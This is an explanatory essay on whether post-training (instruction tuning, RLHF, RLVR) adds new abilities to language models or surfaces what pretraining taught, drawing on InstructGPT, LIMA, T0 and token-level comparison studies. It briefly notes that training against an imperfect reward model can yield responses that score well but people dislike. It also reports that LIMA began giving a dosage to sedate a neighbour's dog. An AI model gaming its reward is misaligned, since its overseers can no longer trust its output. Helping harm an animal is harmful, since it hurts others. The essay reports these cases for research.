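# Do instruction tuning and RLHF add new abilities to language models, or surface what pretraining taught them?

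## What do pretraining and post-training do, and what is the dispute?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the model in stages, and by far the largest is pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model responds, including whether it answers questions, follows instructions, or works through a mathematics problem before giving a result. Models do much better on many tests after post-training, and researchers disagree about why. Some think post-training makes abilities from pretraining usable, while others think it adds new ones.

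### What a base model does with a question

Pretraining produces the base model. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns much more than grammar. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that models learn letter frequencies first, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together, and much later facts such as whether ice cream melts or freezes in a freezer. A model that gets the ice cream wrong predicts some sentences badly, so training adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

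This procedure does not favour answering a question over continuing it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, a base model, might go on to list gravity, relativity and the Big Bang as other things to explain. On a web page, the user's request could easily be one item in such a list, and more items would then be a good prediction. InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3, replied that "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". GPT-3 presumably also had enough information about the Moon landing to answer.

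### The stages after pretraining

Many developers now insert a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. It still uses next-token prediction, but on a smaller, selected body of text, often mathematics, code and instruction-like material. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition, and they use it for any intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with general pretraining data. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists preparation for post-training among the stage's aims and says the term reportedly came from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description.

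Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT, uses the same method as pretraining but on different text. The developer collects pairs of an instruction and a good response, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of each response more probable given its instruction, so the model learns by imitation. The developer can have people write the responses or generate them with a stronger model.

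Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also trains the model using people's judgements of quality. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure behind InstructGPT. It begins with instruction tuning on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors rank between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. This step doesn't change the language model's weights. In the last step, the language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model gives the response a single score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

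Training also subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, in proportion to how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the instruction-tuned model it started as. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so without a penalty like this, training can produce responses that score well but that people would not like.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses much the same loop, but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes that this method needs neither human preference data nor a trained reward model. The drift penalty has also become optional, and *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) treats it as an addition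 to test rather than a standard part of the method.

Both kinds of reinforcement learning reinforce responses that the model in training produced itself, which matters a great deal for the dispute. If all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, a checker that only marks right or wrong gives them the same mark, and the algorithm has no basis for reinforcing one over another. Instruction tuning doesn't have this restriction, because the developer can put any response into the data.

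Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the relative scale of pretraining and post-training. Its developers published the data and checkpoints from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training 100 billion. The "Think" models then went through instruction tuning, a form of preference tuning that works directly on pairs of better and worse responses, and RLVR. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, producing the base model took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine, and a good part of that time was spent trying out settings and evaluating checkpoints.

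The same developers also applied RLVR directly to the smaller base model, without instruction tuning first. This doesn't fully isolate what reinforcement learning adds to plain text prediction, because the mid-training mix deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. A current base model may have been trained on a lot of text that resembles an assistant's output.

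### Two readings of the same gains

The dispute is whether post-training makes abilities the base model already has easier to reach (the surfacing reading) or gives the model abilities the base model lacked (the contribution reading).

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, is an early statement of the view that tuning surfaces existing abilities. It suggests that tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. The argument is that tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so it had little room to teach anything new. This is only a reasonable starting presumption, because a small amount of training could still add a narrow skill. The share also varies: in Olmo 3, post-training took about a sixth of the calendar time, although pretraining still accounted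 for most of the computing.

Nathan Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 developers, defends a later version of the elicitation view in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He compares the base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team starts the season with, and post-training to the aerodynamic changes that then make the car much faster. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 while pretraining stayed mostly unchanged. Both sides agree that post-training can improve a fixed base model, and the gain could come from new abilities or from better use of existing ones. Lambert grants that post-training can teach new skills, but he mainly argues that drawing out existing behaviour takes far fewer resources. He rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, the stricter idea that tuning teaches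 little beyond a format for talking to users.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that whether post-training adds abilities or surfaces existing ones depends on what information entered the training. They therefore reject classifying instruction tuning as mere imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Imitation can teach a model behaviour that the base model would not have produced on its own, if the demonstrations come from a stronger model or an extensive search. Reinforcement learning with a strong drift penalty may only shift probability among responses that the base model already gives.

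What should experiments find, then, if one reading or the other is right?

The two views predict different effects from increasing the size of the tuning set. If the ability is already there, a few examples should bring it out, and further examples should add little. If post-training teaches the ability, gains should keep growing with more numerous and varied examples, and should be smaller on skills the examples don't cover. Real results can be hard to interpret. Lambert discusses OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset on which performance improved with up to 14.3 million instructions. People who think post-training teaches skills cite results like this, but Lambert observes that the vast majority of the gain comes near the beginning, which he sees as support for his own view that post-training brings out existing abilities.

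Prompting changes no weights, so it looks like a cleaner test. If tuning surfaces existing abilities, a well-chosen prompt should recover much of what tuning achieves, whereas if tuning adds new ones, a gap should remain however good the prompt is. A prompt that works is decent evidence that the ability was already present, though a long prompt full of worked examples also supplies information. A failed prompt is weaker evidence that the ability was absent, because a better prompt might have worked.

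Repeated sampling has become the most popular test for reasoning, usually measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If reinforcement learning only surfaces abilities, the tuned model should score clearly higher when each model gets one attempt, and the base model should catch up when each gets hundreds. If the training adds something, the tuned model should also solve problems that the base model still fails at large k. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, expects both patterns, in different circumstances. Where the base model already produces complete solutions occasionally, training should mostly raise pass@k at small k. Where it can carry out each step of a solution but rarely combines them, successful training should raise pass@k at large k as well. Qu therefore argues that the general question can't be answered without specifying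 the state of the base model.

The word "lacked" is also hard to apply, because a language model assigns some probability, however tiny, to almost any sequence of tokens. In a strict sense, then, a base model can produce every correct answer. Both Qu and Li and Liu therefore ask what the model produces within a feasible number of attempts. But a researcher who allows enough attempts may count a solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts as already present, just like one that turns up once in five. When a problem has few possible answers, lucky guesses make it even harder to tell whether the model already had the ability.

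The two readings differ on how much a larger base model should help. On the surfacing reading, the same post-training should get more out of a larger model, because pretraining has taught it more. A small tuned model may still beat a large untuned one, as happened with InstructGPT, but the large model should do better once both are tuned. On the contribution reading, good post-training data could make a small model as good as a larger one at the skills the data teaches. I doubt that comparing tuned models of different sizes can settle the dispute alone, because a larger model might also be a better learner. Interconnects notes that bigger base models can absorb more diverse changes than small ones. If the large model does better after tuning, the reason could be stored ability, easier teaching, or some of each.

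### What the scaling hypothesis has at stake

The scaling hypothesis is roughly the claim that more computation, spent on larger networks and more data, brings more ability. In Gwern's strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". He attributes a "weak scaling hypothesis" to DeepMind, in which size matters but researchers still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) use the labels differently in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. Their weak version is that error falls predictably with compute, and their strong version is that new abilities unexpectedly emerge as error falls.

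Two narrower claims are more useful for the dispute about post-training. The strong claim is that more pretraining compute is enough to increase ability. The weak claim is that pretraining compute is the main input, but other steps are also necessary.

The strong form needs something like the surfacing reading. Base models are poor at showing what they can do, and many of the headline scores belong to tuned models. Someone who holds the strong form has to say that the tuned score reveals an ability which pretraining had already produced. If post-training supplied part of that ability, pretraining compute was not enough. (A believer in scale more broadly could shrug at this, since reinforcement learning also uses compute, and Gwern's version is not confined to pretraining.)

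The weak form is compatible with either reading, but it limits how much post-training can contribute, because "main input" is a claim about relative shares. The weak form still holds if post-training adds a little to the large amount a model learned in pretraining, but if most of the ability on some task comes from the post-training data, it is wrong about that task.

Even if post-training only surfaces abilities the base model already has, pretraining scale may not explain them. A base model can have an ability because it is large and was trained on a lot of text, or because the text included the right kind of material, such as a mid-training mix full of solved mathematics problems. Only the first is an effect of pretraining scale, which refers to the amount of parameters, data and compute, not to what the data contained. The answer also depends on how mid-training is classified. Ettinger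 and colleagues count it as part of building the base model, whereas Interconnects lists it among the post-training techniques, so the same gain can be attributed to either stage.

### Origin, access and credit

Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of 200, and after RLVR it solves the problem nearly every time. The base model could already produce the solution, so the ability came from pretraining or mid-training. RLVR made the ability much easier to reach, so that a user can now rely on it. Which stage gets credit for the improvement depends on the comparison. If we compare the same base model before and after RLVR, the improvement is due to RLVR. But a worse base model given the same RLVR might have produced no correct attempt to reinforce, and by that comparison the improvement looks like the result of earlier training. To credit the *scale* of pretraining,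 one would need to show that a smaller model with the same data mix and the same RLVR did worse.

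## What did it show that small tuned models beat much larger untuned ones?

In the best-known comparison of a small model with a large one, Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This is limited evidence that tuning matters more than size, because the comparison changed both together. It also measured which outputs people liked, which isn't quite the same as measuring which model can do more.

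### How OpenAI ran the comparison

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and chose them partly by how well their rankings of outputs agreed with the researchers' own. The contractors wrote the roughly 13,000 demonstrations and ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Another 31,000 or so prompts had no human labels and served only as input for the reinforcement learning stage.

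Most of the demonstration prompts came from the contractors. The other two sets came mainly or wholly from customers who had been trying early versions of InstructGPT in the Playground, OpenAI's web interface for its models. The test prompts also came from Playground customers, though different ones. So OpenAI had tuned InstructGPT, but not GPT-3, on the kind of request on which people later judged both models.

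The researchers trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. At each size they compared plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt (one that includes worked examples), a model with instruction tuning only, and the full InstructGPT. Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida competed to find the best few-shot prompt. Each spent an hour trying prompts on GPT-3, and the team kept the one the reward model scored highest.

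Contractors then compared each model's outputs with those of one fixed opponent, the 175-billion-parameter model with instruction tuning only, which the researchers chose because it performed near the middle of the range. A win rate of 50% would mean that people preferred the two equally often. Plain GPT-3 did worst, adding a few-shot prompt helped, instruction tuning helped more, and reinforcement learning helped further. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT had a higher win rate than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. This result seems to come from comparing each model separately with the same opponent, which is a normal way to rank models but doesn't measure how often people would prefer the small model to GPT-3 head to head.

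Ouyang and colleagues' figures for direct comparisons with GPT-3 are for the large InstructGPT, not the 1.3-billion model. People preferred the large InstructGPT to the 175-billion GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. The two models are the same size, so only the tuning differs. The prompt, found in an hour of searching, raised GPT-3's share from 15% to 29%, where 50% would be parity. It therefore recovered a fair part of what tuning had achieved, but less than half. A better prompt might have recovered more.

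The contractors whose preferences shaped the training also did much of the judging, which could have biased the result. But a separate group who had produced no training data ranked the models in much the same way. The result also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which suit a base model better.

### What the contractors were judging

Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing, and another 11% asked for brainstorming. The researchers' illustrative prompts include a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career, and one for a short story about a bear who makes friends with a seal at the beach. A model probably doesn't need 175 billion parameters to know enough for either, but it does need to respond to the request. GPT-3 failed to do so more often than the tuned models, and it was worse at keeping to explicit constraints,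 such as a limit of two paragraphs.

A model can fail to follow an instruction even when it has the underlying ability. Asked in French for a story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced three more story requests in French. InstructGPT at the same size wrote the story. Over 96% of OpenAI's tuning data was in English, so the tuning can hardly have taught the model French. When another user asked what a list does in a piece of code, GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, as if continuing an exam paper, although it answered the question in about half of repeated attempts. The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations, not measurements, but they fit well with the view that tuning surfaces what pretraining taught.

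The size gap looks different on tests with right answers. Ouyang and colleagues also ran their models on public benchmarks, four of which are in the table. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage. SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some arithmetic and comparison. The prompts included worked examples, so an untuned model had a fair chance of recognising the task.

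| Benchmark (score out of 100) | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 |

On all four, the large GPT-3 is well ahead of the small InstructGPT. The large model scores about 9 to 26 points higher than the small one, whether both are tuned or neither is. Tuning changes the score by less than four points, and lowers it more often than it raises it. But when summarising news without worked examples, the small InstructGPT scored slightly higher than the large GPT-3 (21.4 against 19.6 on a measure of overlap with a reference summary). A model can also lose a lot of points on summarisation by producing the wrong kind of text.

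RLHF alone lowered several of these scores, a drop OpenAI calls an "alignment tax". To limit this drop, OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text back in during reinforcement learning for the final InstructGPT models, with eight pretraining examples for every training episode. This reversed much of the drop, but some scores, such as those for translation, remained lower.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, human raters found InstructGPT generally more truthful and informative than GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Raters had preferred this same model to a much larger GPT-3, so that preference shouldn't be taken as evidence that tuning made it more accurate.

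The 1.3-billion-parameter model also learned from a larger model's scores. OpenAI trained every size with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, which it had built from a pretrained GPT-3. A single score can't convey a fact or a worked solution, but it can favour a good answer that the small model would not have recognised as good, and some of the small model's success may come from that.

### Summaries and standard language tests

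An earlier OpenAI experiment avoided the oversized reward model by making each reward model the same size as the model it trained. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times larger, the figure was 43%.

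The researchers had already tuned that larger model to imitate the authors' summaries, so the comparison is between two kinds of tuning, not between a tuned model and an untuned one. Ten times the size didn't make up for the weaker kind of tuning. Stiennon and colleagues suggest that imitation is weaker because the model has to assign probability to all the human examples, including the poor ones, and because the training penalises trivial errors in the same way as invented facts.

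Part of the feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Length explains about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter models. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion feedback model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. Judging the value of size requires comparing models with the same kind of tuning, and size still helped there: the 6.7-billion feedback model clearly beat the 1.3-billion one.

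T0 beat a much larger model on accuracy, so the doubts about human preference don't apply here. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes how a large collaboration rewrote existing language datasets as plain-English instructions and tuned T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, on them. The team left four kinds of task out of the tuning, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another and working out which noun a pronoun refers to. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of the 11 datasets for these tasks, despite being about 16 times smaller. It also beat its own base model on all 11 with the same prompts.

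The comparison between T0 and its base model holds size fixed and tests unfamiliar kinds of task, so it is good evidence that tuning produced a general improvement. It doesn't show where the improvement came from. The collaboration suspected that pretraining text already includes many worked examples of tasks, such as web pages that list trivia questions with their answers. If so, T0's tuning gave the model a more concentrated form of the training it had already received.

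The comparison with GPT-3 is harder to interpret, because the pretraining differed too. T0 started from T5, an older model with a different architecture, which was pretrained on a trillion tokens and then on another 100 billion in a later adaptation. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, judging by the compute OpenAI reports and a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token. So T0's base model was 16 times smaller than GPT-3 but had trained on more than three times as much text. By the same rule, GPT-3's pretraining took only about four to nine times as much compute as T5's. The range is wide because T5 processes its input and output in different halves of the network, and that compute can be counted in different ways.

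OpenAI also tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the T0 data and, separately, on a similar collection called FLAN. After about a million examples from either, it did roughly as well on customers' prompts as untuned GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt. It did worse than the model tuned on 13,000 demonstrations, and people preferred the full InstructGPT to both the T0 and FLAN versions nearly 80% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets' focus on classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

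Tuning on similar data helped an 11-billion-parameter model match GPT-3 on academic tasks but did little for a 175-billion-parameter model on everyday requests. The number of examples mattered less than how well they fitted the test. This result is consistent both with tuning teaching skills and with tuning surfacing abilities, because the T0 and FLAN data may have taught the wrong skills or brought out the wrong behaviour.

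### The cost of tuning and what OpenAI inferred from it

Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. For the 175-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8% of the pretraining figure.

OpenAI drew two conclusions. Its paper concluded that, for the kinds of task OpenAI's customers brought, RLHF had made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size had, so for the time being money was better spent on aligning existing models than on training larger ones. The company's blog post inferred that such cheap tuning "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do. These conclusions are compatible, although the first seems to make pretraining less important than people thought and the second more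 important. If a large model has an ability that users can rarely get at, cheap tuning that makes it available could easily be worth more to them than another expensive increase in size.

How good is the step from low cost to little new ability?

A small share of a model's training compute can account for a large share of its performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and estimated how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. For most techniques it was more than a fivefold increase, and for some more than a twentyfold one, although fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

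This is compatible with OpenAI's argument, because a technique that surfaces existing abilities would also produce large gains for little compute. Davidson and colleagues measure gains on benchmarks, which don't show whether the model already had the ability. Their survey also covers prompting methods and tools such as a web browser, which gives a model access to information that its weights may not contain.

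The size of the tuning data is more informative, because it limits how much tuning could have taught. The demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for prompts written by contractors and 88 for prompts from customers. They total roughly 600,000 tokens, about as much text as a handful of novels. The rankings contain even less information. An ordering of nine outputs carries at most about 18 bits (the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible orders), so one ranking for each of the 33,000 prompts would yield less than 80 kilobytes. This is too little data to teach a working knowledge of French, programming and world history, so OpenAI's inference looks right for broad knowledge.

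This evidence is much weaker for a particular skill or habit. On tasks such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. A few thousand demonstrations might be enough to teach a model to stick to its source. Or GPT-3 might already have been able to do this, but nothing in a plain prompt made it do so. Tuning would take little compute in both cases, so the 1.8% figure doesn't show which explanation is right.

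The compute of a tuning run also leaves out whatever went into producing the examples. This hardly matters for 600,000 tokens written by contractors. But a developer can instead take the examples from a much larger model, and then a tuning run that uses little compute may pass on some of what the larger model learned from far more compute in pretraining.

### Small reasoning models and their teachers

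This kind of borrowing is now routine. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer. Developers often make small ones by distillation, tuning a small "student" model on prompts, traces and answers that a larger "teacher" model generated. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that students can also pick up their teachers' faults, including needlessly long traces.

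*Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) distilled the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a very large model, into a range of smaller models and tested them on identifying a medical condition with the help of retrieved documents. The smaller models performed comparably to models more than ten times their size, though they did not beat them.

The developers compared the distilled model at 1.5 billion parameters with an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size, and gave both the same documents. The distilled model was much better at predicting the condition. Since size and documents were equal, the improvement came from training on the reasoning of its teacher, R1. The retrieved documents also matter, because they supply facts that a small model may not have stored. This case doesn't show that a small model can match a large one without help, since both the reasoning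 and many of the facts came from outside.

Small models seem to have trouble reaching this level through reinforcement learning alone. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) cites DeepSeek's own report that tuning small models on a large model's traces works better than applying reinforcement learning to them directly. This is unsurprising, since a weak model produces fewer correct attempts to reinforce. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) claims that a teacher's traces can also add new "reasoning primitives", which reinforcement learning can then explore. The paper uses this claim to motivate its experiments on which traces to select. If the claim is right, distillation is a clear case of tuning adding a new ability, which comes from another model.

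Even so, a student's size limits what it can learn from a larger model. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026), a paper on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, points out that a teacher's trace may include abandoned attempts whose misleading content carries over into later steps. Even a correct trace may be too hard to learn from, and small models sometimes gain more from shorter, simpler ones.

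Parameter counts also don't reflect the compute needed for long answers. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) note that reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary responses. A developer who trains a small model on traces could have spent the same compute on a larger model with ordinary responses. To compare these options, they had one teacher model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained models on each set of outputs. The reasoning data was among the best uses of compute only on open-ended tasks, and only for models with at least 7 billion parameters. Even there, a mixture with 25% to 50% reasoning data gave most of the accuracy gain with much less compute.

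In the remaining conditions, a developer with a fixed budget could do at least as well by training on ordinary responses, in some cases with a larger model. A small reasoning model that performs as well as a much larger one often does more computation per answer than its size suggests. If it learned from a teacher's traces, producing it also required pretraining the teacher.

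## How little does it take to turn a base model into an assistant?

If tuning mostly surfaces what pretraining taught, a developer should need far less data than the tens of thousands of prompts OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Since 2023, researchers have tried to turn base models into assistants with a thousand training examples, with a short prompt and no training, and by training only on poems. Most of these attempts worked to some degree, but how close they came to a fully tuned model depended on the base model and how demanding the test was.

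### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means both instruction tuning and RLHF. A base model might follow a question with a forum thread, an exam paper, a list of similar questions or a helpful answer, and each of these is a subdistribution of the text it can produce. On this view, tuning makes the helpful answer the default, but the base model could already have supplied its content.

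Zhou and colleagues infer that if tuning is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough. Success with a small set wouldn't prove that tuning is mostly style, though, because a small set might also teach a new but narrow skill. Their hypothesis is also worded so loosely that it is hard to test decisively, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) restates it formally in terms of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

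To test the corollary, Zhou and colleagues tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts paired with responses, and used no RLHF. They took 400 of the pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style, that of a helpful assistant. For instance, they dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and often began their own answers by acknowledging the question.

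LIMA's 1,000 training examples total about 750,000 tokens, more than the roughly 600,000 in InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations. Nearly half of LIMA's tokens come from wikiHow articles. LIMA did use far fewer prompts than InstructGPT, and no human rankings.

Crowd workers compared the tuned model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF. These figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of comparisons. This was a strong result for April 2023, given that LIMA was tuned on so few examples and without RLHF.

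Zhou and colleagues conclude that pretraining matters more than large-scale instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The comparisons with these four rivals can't support this conclusion, because they all had different base models. DaVinci003 might have lost because LLaMA was the better base model, and GPT-4 might have won because its base model was better still. To find out what RLHF adds, the researchers would have had to apply it to LLaMA 65B and compare the result with LIMA.

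The fifth model, a version of Alpaca, did have the same base model as LIMA. The researchers made it by tuning LLaMA 65B on 52,000 automatically generated examples, and people tended to prefer LIMA. This is good evidence that a few careful examples can beat many mediocre ones, but it doesn't show what RLHF does, since neither model had it.

The test prompts may also have suited LIMA. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 themselves. Different people wrote the training and test prompts, but the researchers admit that the two groups had significant contact beforehand. Of the 50 test prompts for which they examined LIMA's responses, 43 had a training example in a related format. LIMA met the requirements of 88% of those 50 prompts and 80% of a set of 20 with no related example. This suggests that familiarity wasn't the main reason for its success, although 20 prompts is a small sample.

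LIMA's training data wasn't enough for some behaviours. Only 13 training examples showed how to handle a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but it was less reliable when the user didn't state the harmful purpose openly. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep the dog quiet, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and began to give a dosage. Zhou and colleagues also concede that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak response.

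### More examples, and 30 conversations

Zhou and colleagues also tuned a smaller LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each set, varied questions from Stack Exchange led to higher grades than wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by about half a point. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not improve the grades.

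The flat curve fits the view that tuning surfaces what pretraining taught. But a helpfulness grade on open-ended prompts may miss improvements in knowledge or reasoning. Other researchers have since tested LIMA-style tuning on mathematics, where errors are easier to detect. The advantage of varied prompts is harder to interpret, because they could teach a wider range of skills or just show the model that the same helpful style suits many kinds of request. The LIMA researchers acknowledge that the two websites also differ in other ways.

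Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had one prompt and one response, so the training contained no follow-up questions. LIMA could still refer back to earlier messages, but in six of ten live conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then tuned the base model again, adding 30 conversations to the 1,000 examples. Excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46.

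The LIMA researchers argue that such a large improvement from 30 examples must reflect an ability that pretraining had already taught. That is plausible for most of what a conversation requires, especially since LIMA could converse a little without the extra examples. Still, 30 examples may be enough to teach a habit, such as treating "could you turn it into a fictional essay?" as a request to rewrite the previous answer. It is partly a matter of definition whether such a habit is a new ability or a format. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the researchers graded the conversations themselves and had only ten with each model.

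### Comparing the two models token by token

LIMA's success indicates how little data a developer might need, but it doesn't show what tuning changes. To find out, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared tuned models with their base models, token by token.

The researchers first gave a question to the tuned model and recorded its answer, always taking the most probable next token. Then, for each token in that answer, they gave the base model the question and the part of the answer before that token. They ranked all possible next tokens by the probability the base model assigned them and checked where the tuned model's token came. A position is "unshifted" if the tuned model's token ranks first, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

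In Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tokens were the ones its base model ranked most likely, and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. Lin and colleagues call the other 7.8% "shifted" tokens. They ran the same test on two other pairs of models and reported that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted across the three pairs, though their conclusion gives 5% to 8%, which fits the Llama-2-7B result better.

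The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. They included "However", "Here" and "Thank", and words that begin refusals or warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried information tended to be unshifted. In one example, where the answer was the Chihuahua, the base model ranked the breed's name and facts about its size first. Shifts became rarer as an answer went on.

This is good evidence about what the base model knows. If the base model ranks the right fact first once the sentence reaches the point where a fact belongs, tuning probably did not teach that fact. The test is weaker evidence about how the model gets to that point.

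At every position, the base model is given everything the tuned model has written so far, so it never has to produce the whole answer itself. Given only the question, it might have continued with more questions instead of answering. The tuned model's text already establishes that an answer will follow, how it is structured and any intermediate steps. For example, few continuations make sense after "Here are some common types of renewable energy: 1." We would expect the decline in shifts later in the answer, because the base model by then has more of the tuned model's answer as context.

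Small shares also add up over a long answer. At these rates, a 300-token answer contains about 67 tokens that were not the base model's first choice, including about 23 that were not in its top three. Any of these could change the rest of the answer. For example, this classification counts "cannot" as a stylistic token, but that word may determine whether the user gets an answer.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point with chess. A weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on, say, 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. The number of changes therefore doesn't measure how much a model would have to learn to make them.

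*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a paper from a team at Alibaba, gives direct evidence that a few tokens can matter this much in reasoning models. It compared base models with versions tuned by RLVR on competition mathematics. The two models' predictions were almost the same at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. Inserting a small fraction of the tuned model's tokens into the base model's solutions during generation gradually recovered the gain in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the tuned model's solutions removed it. Instruction tuning changes more positions than RLVR does, so this result doesn't directly apply to chat models. It also leaves open whether the decisive tokens reflect a new ability, since RLVR mostly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates in the base model.

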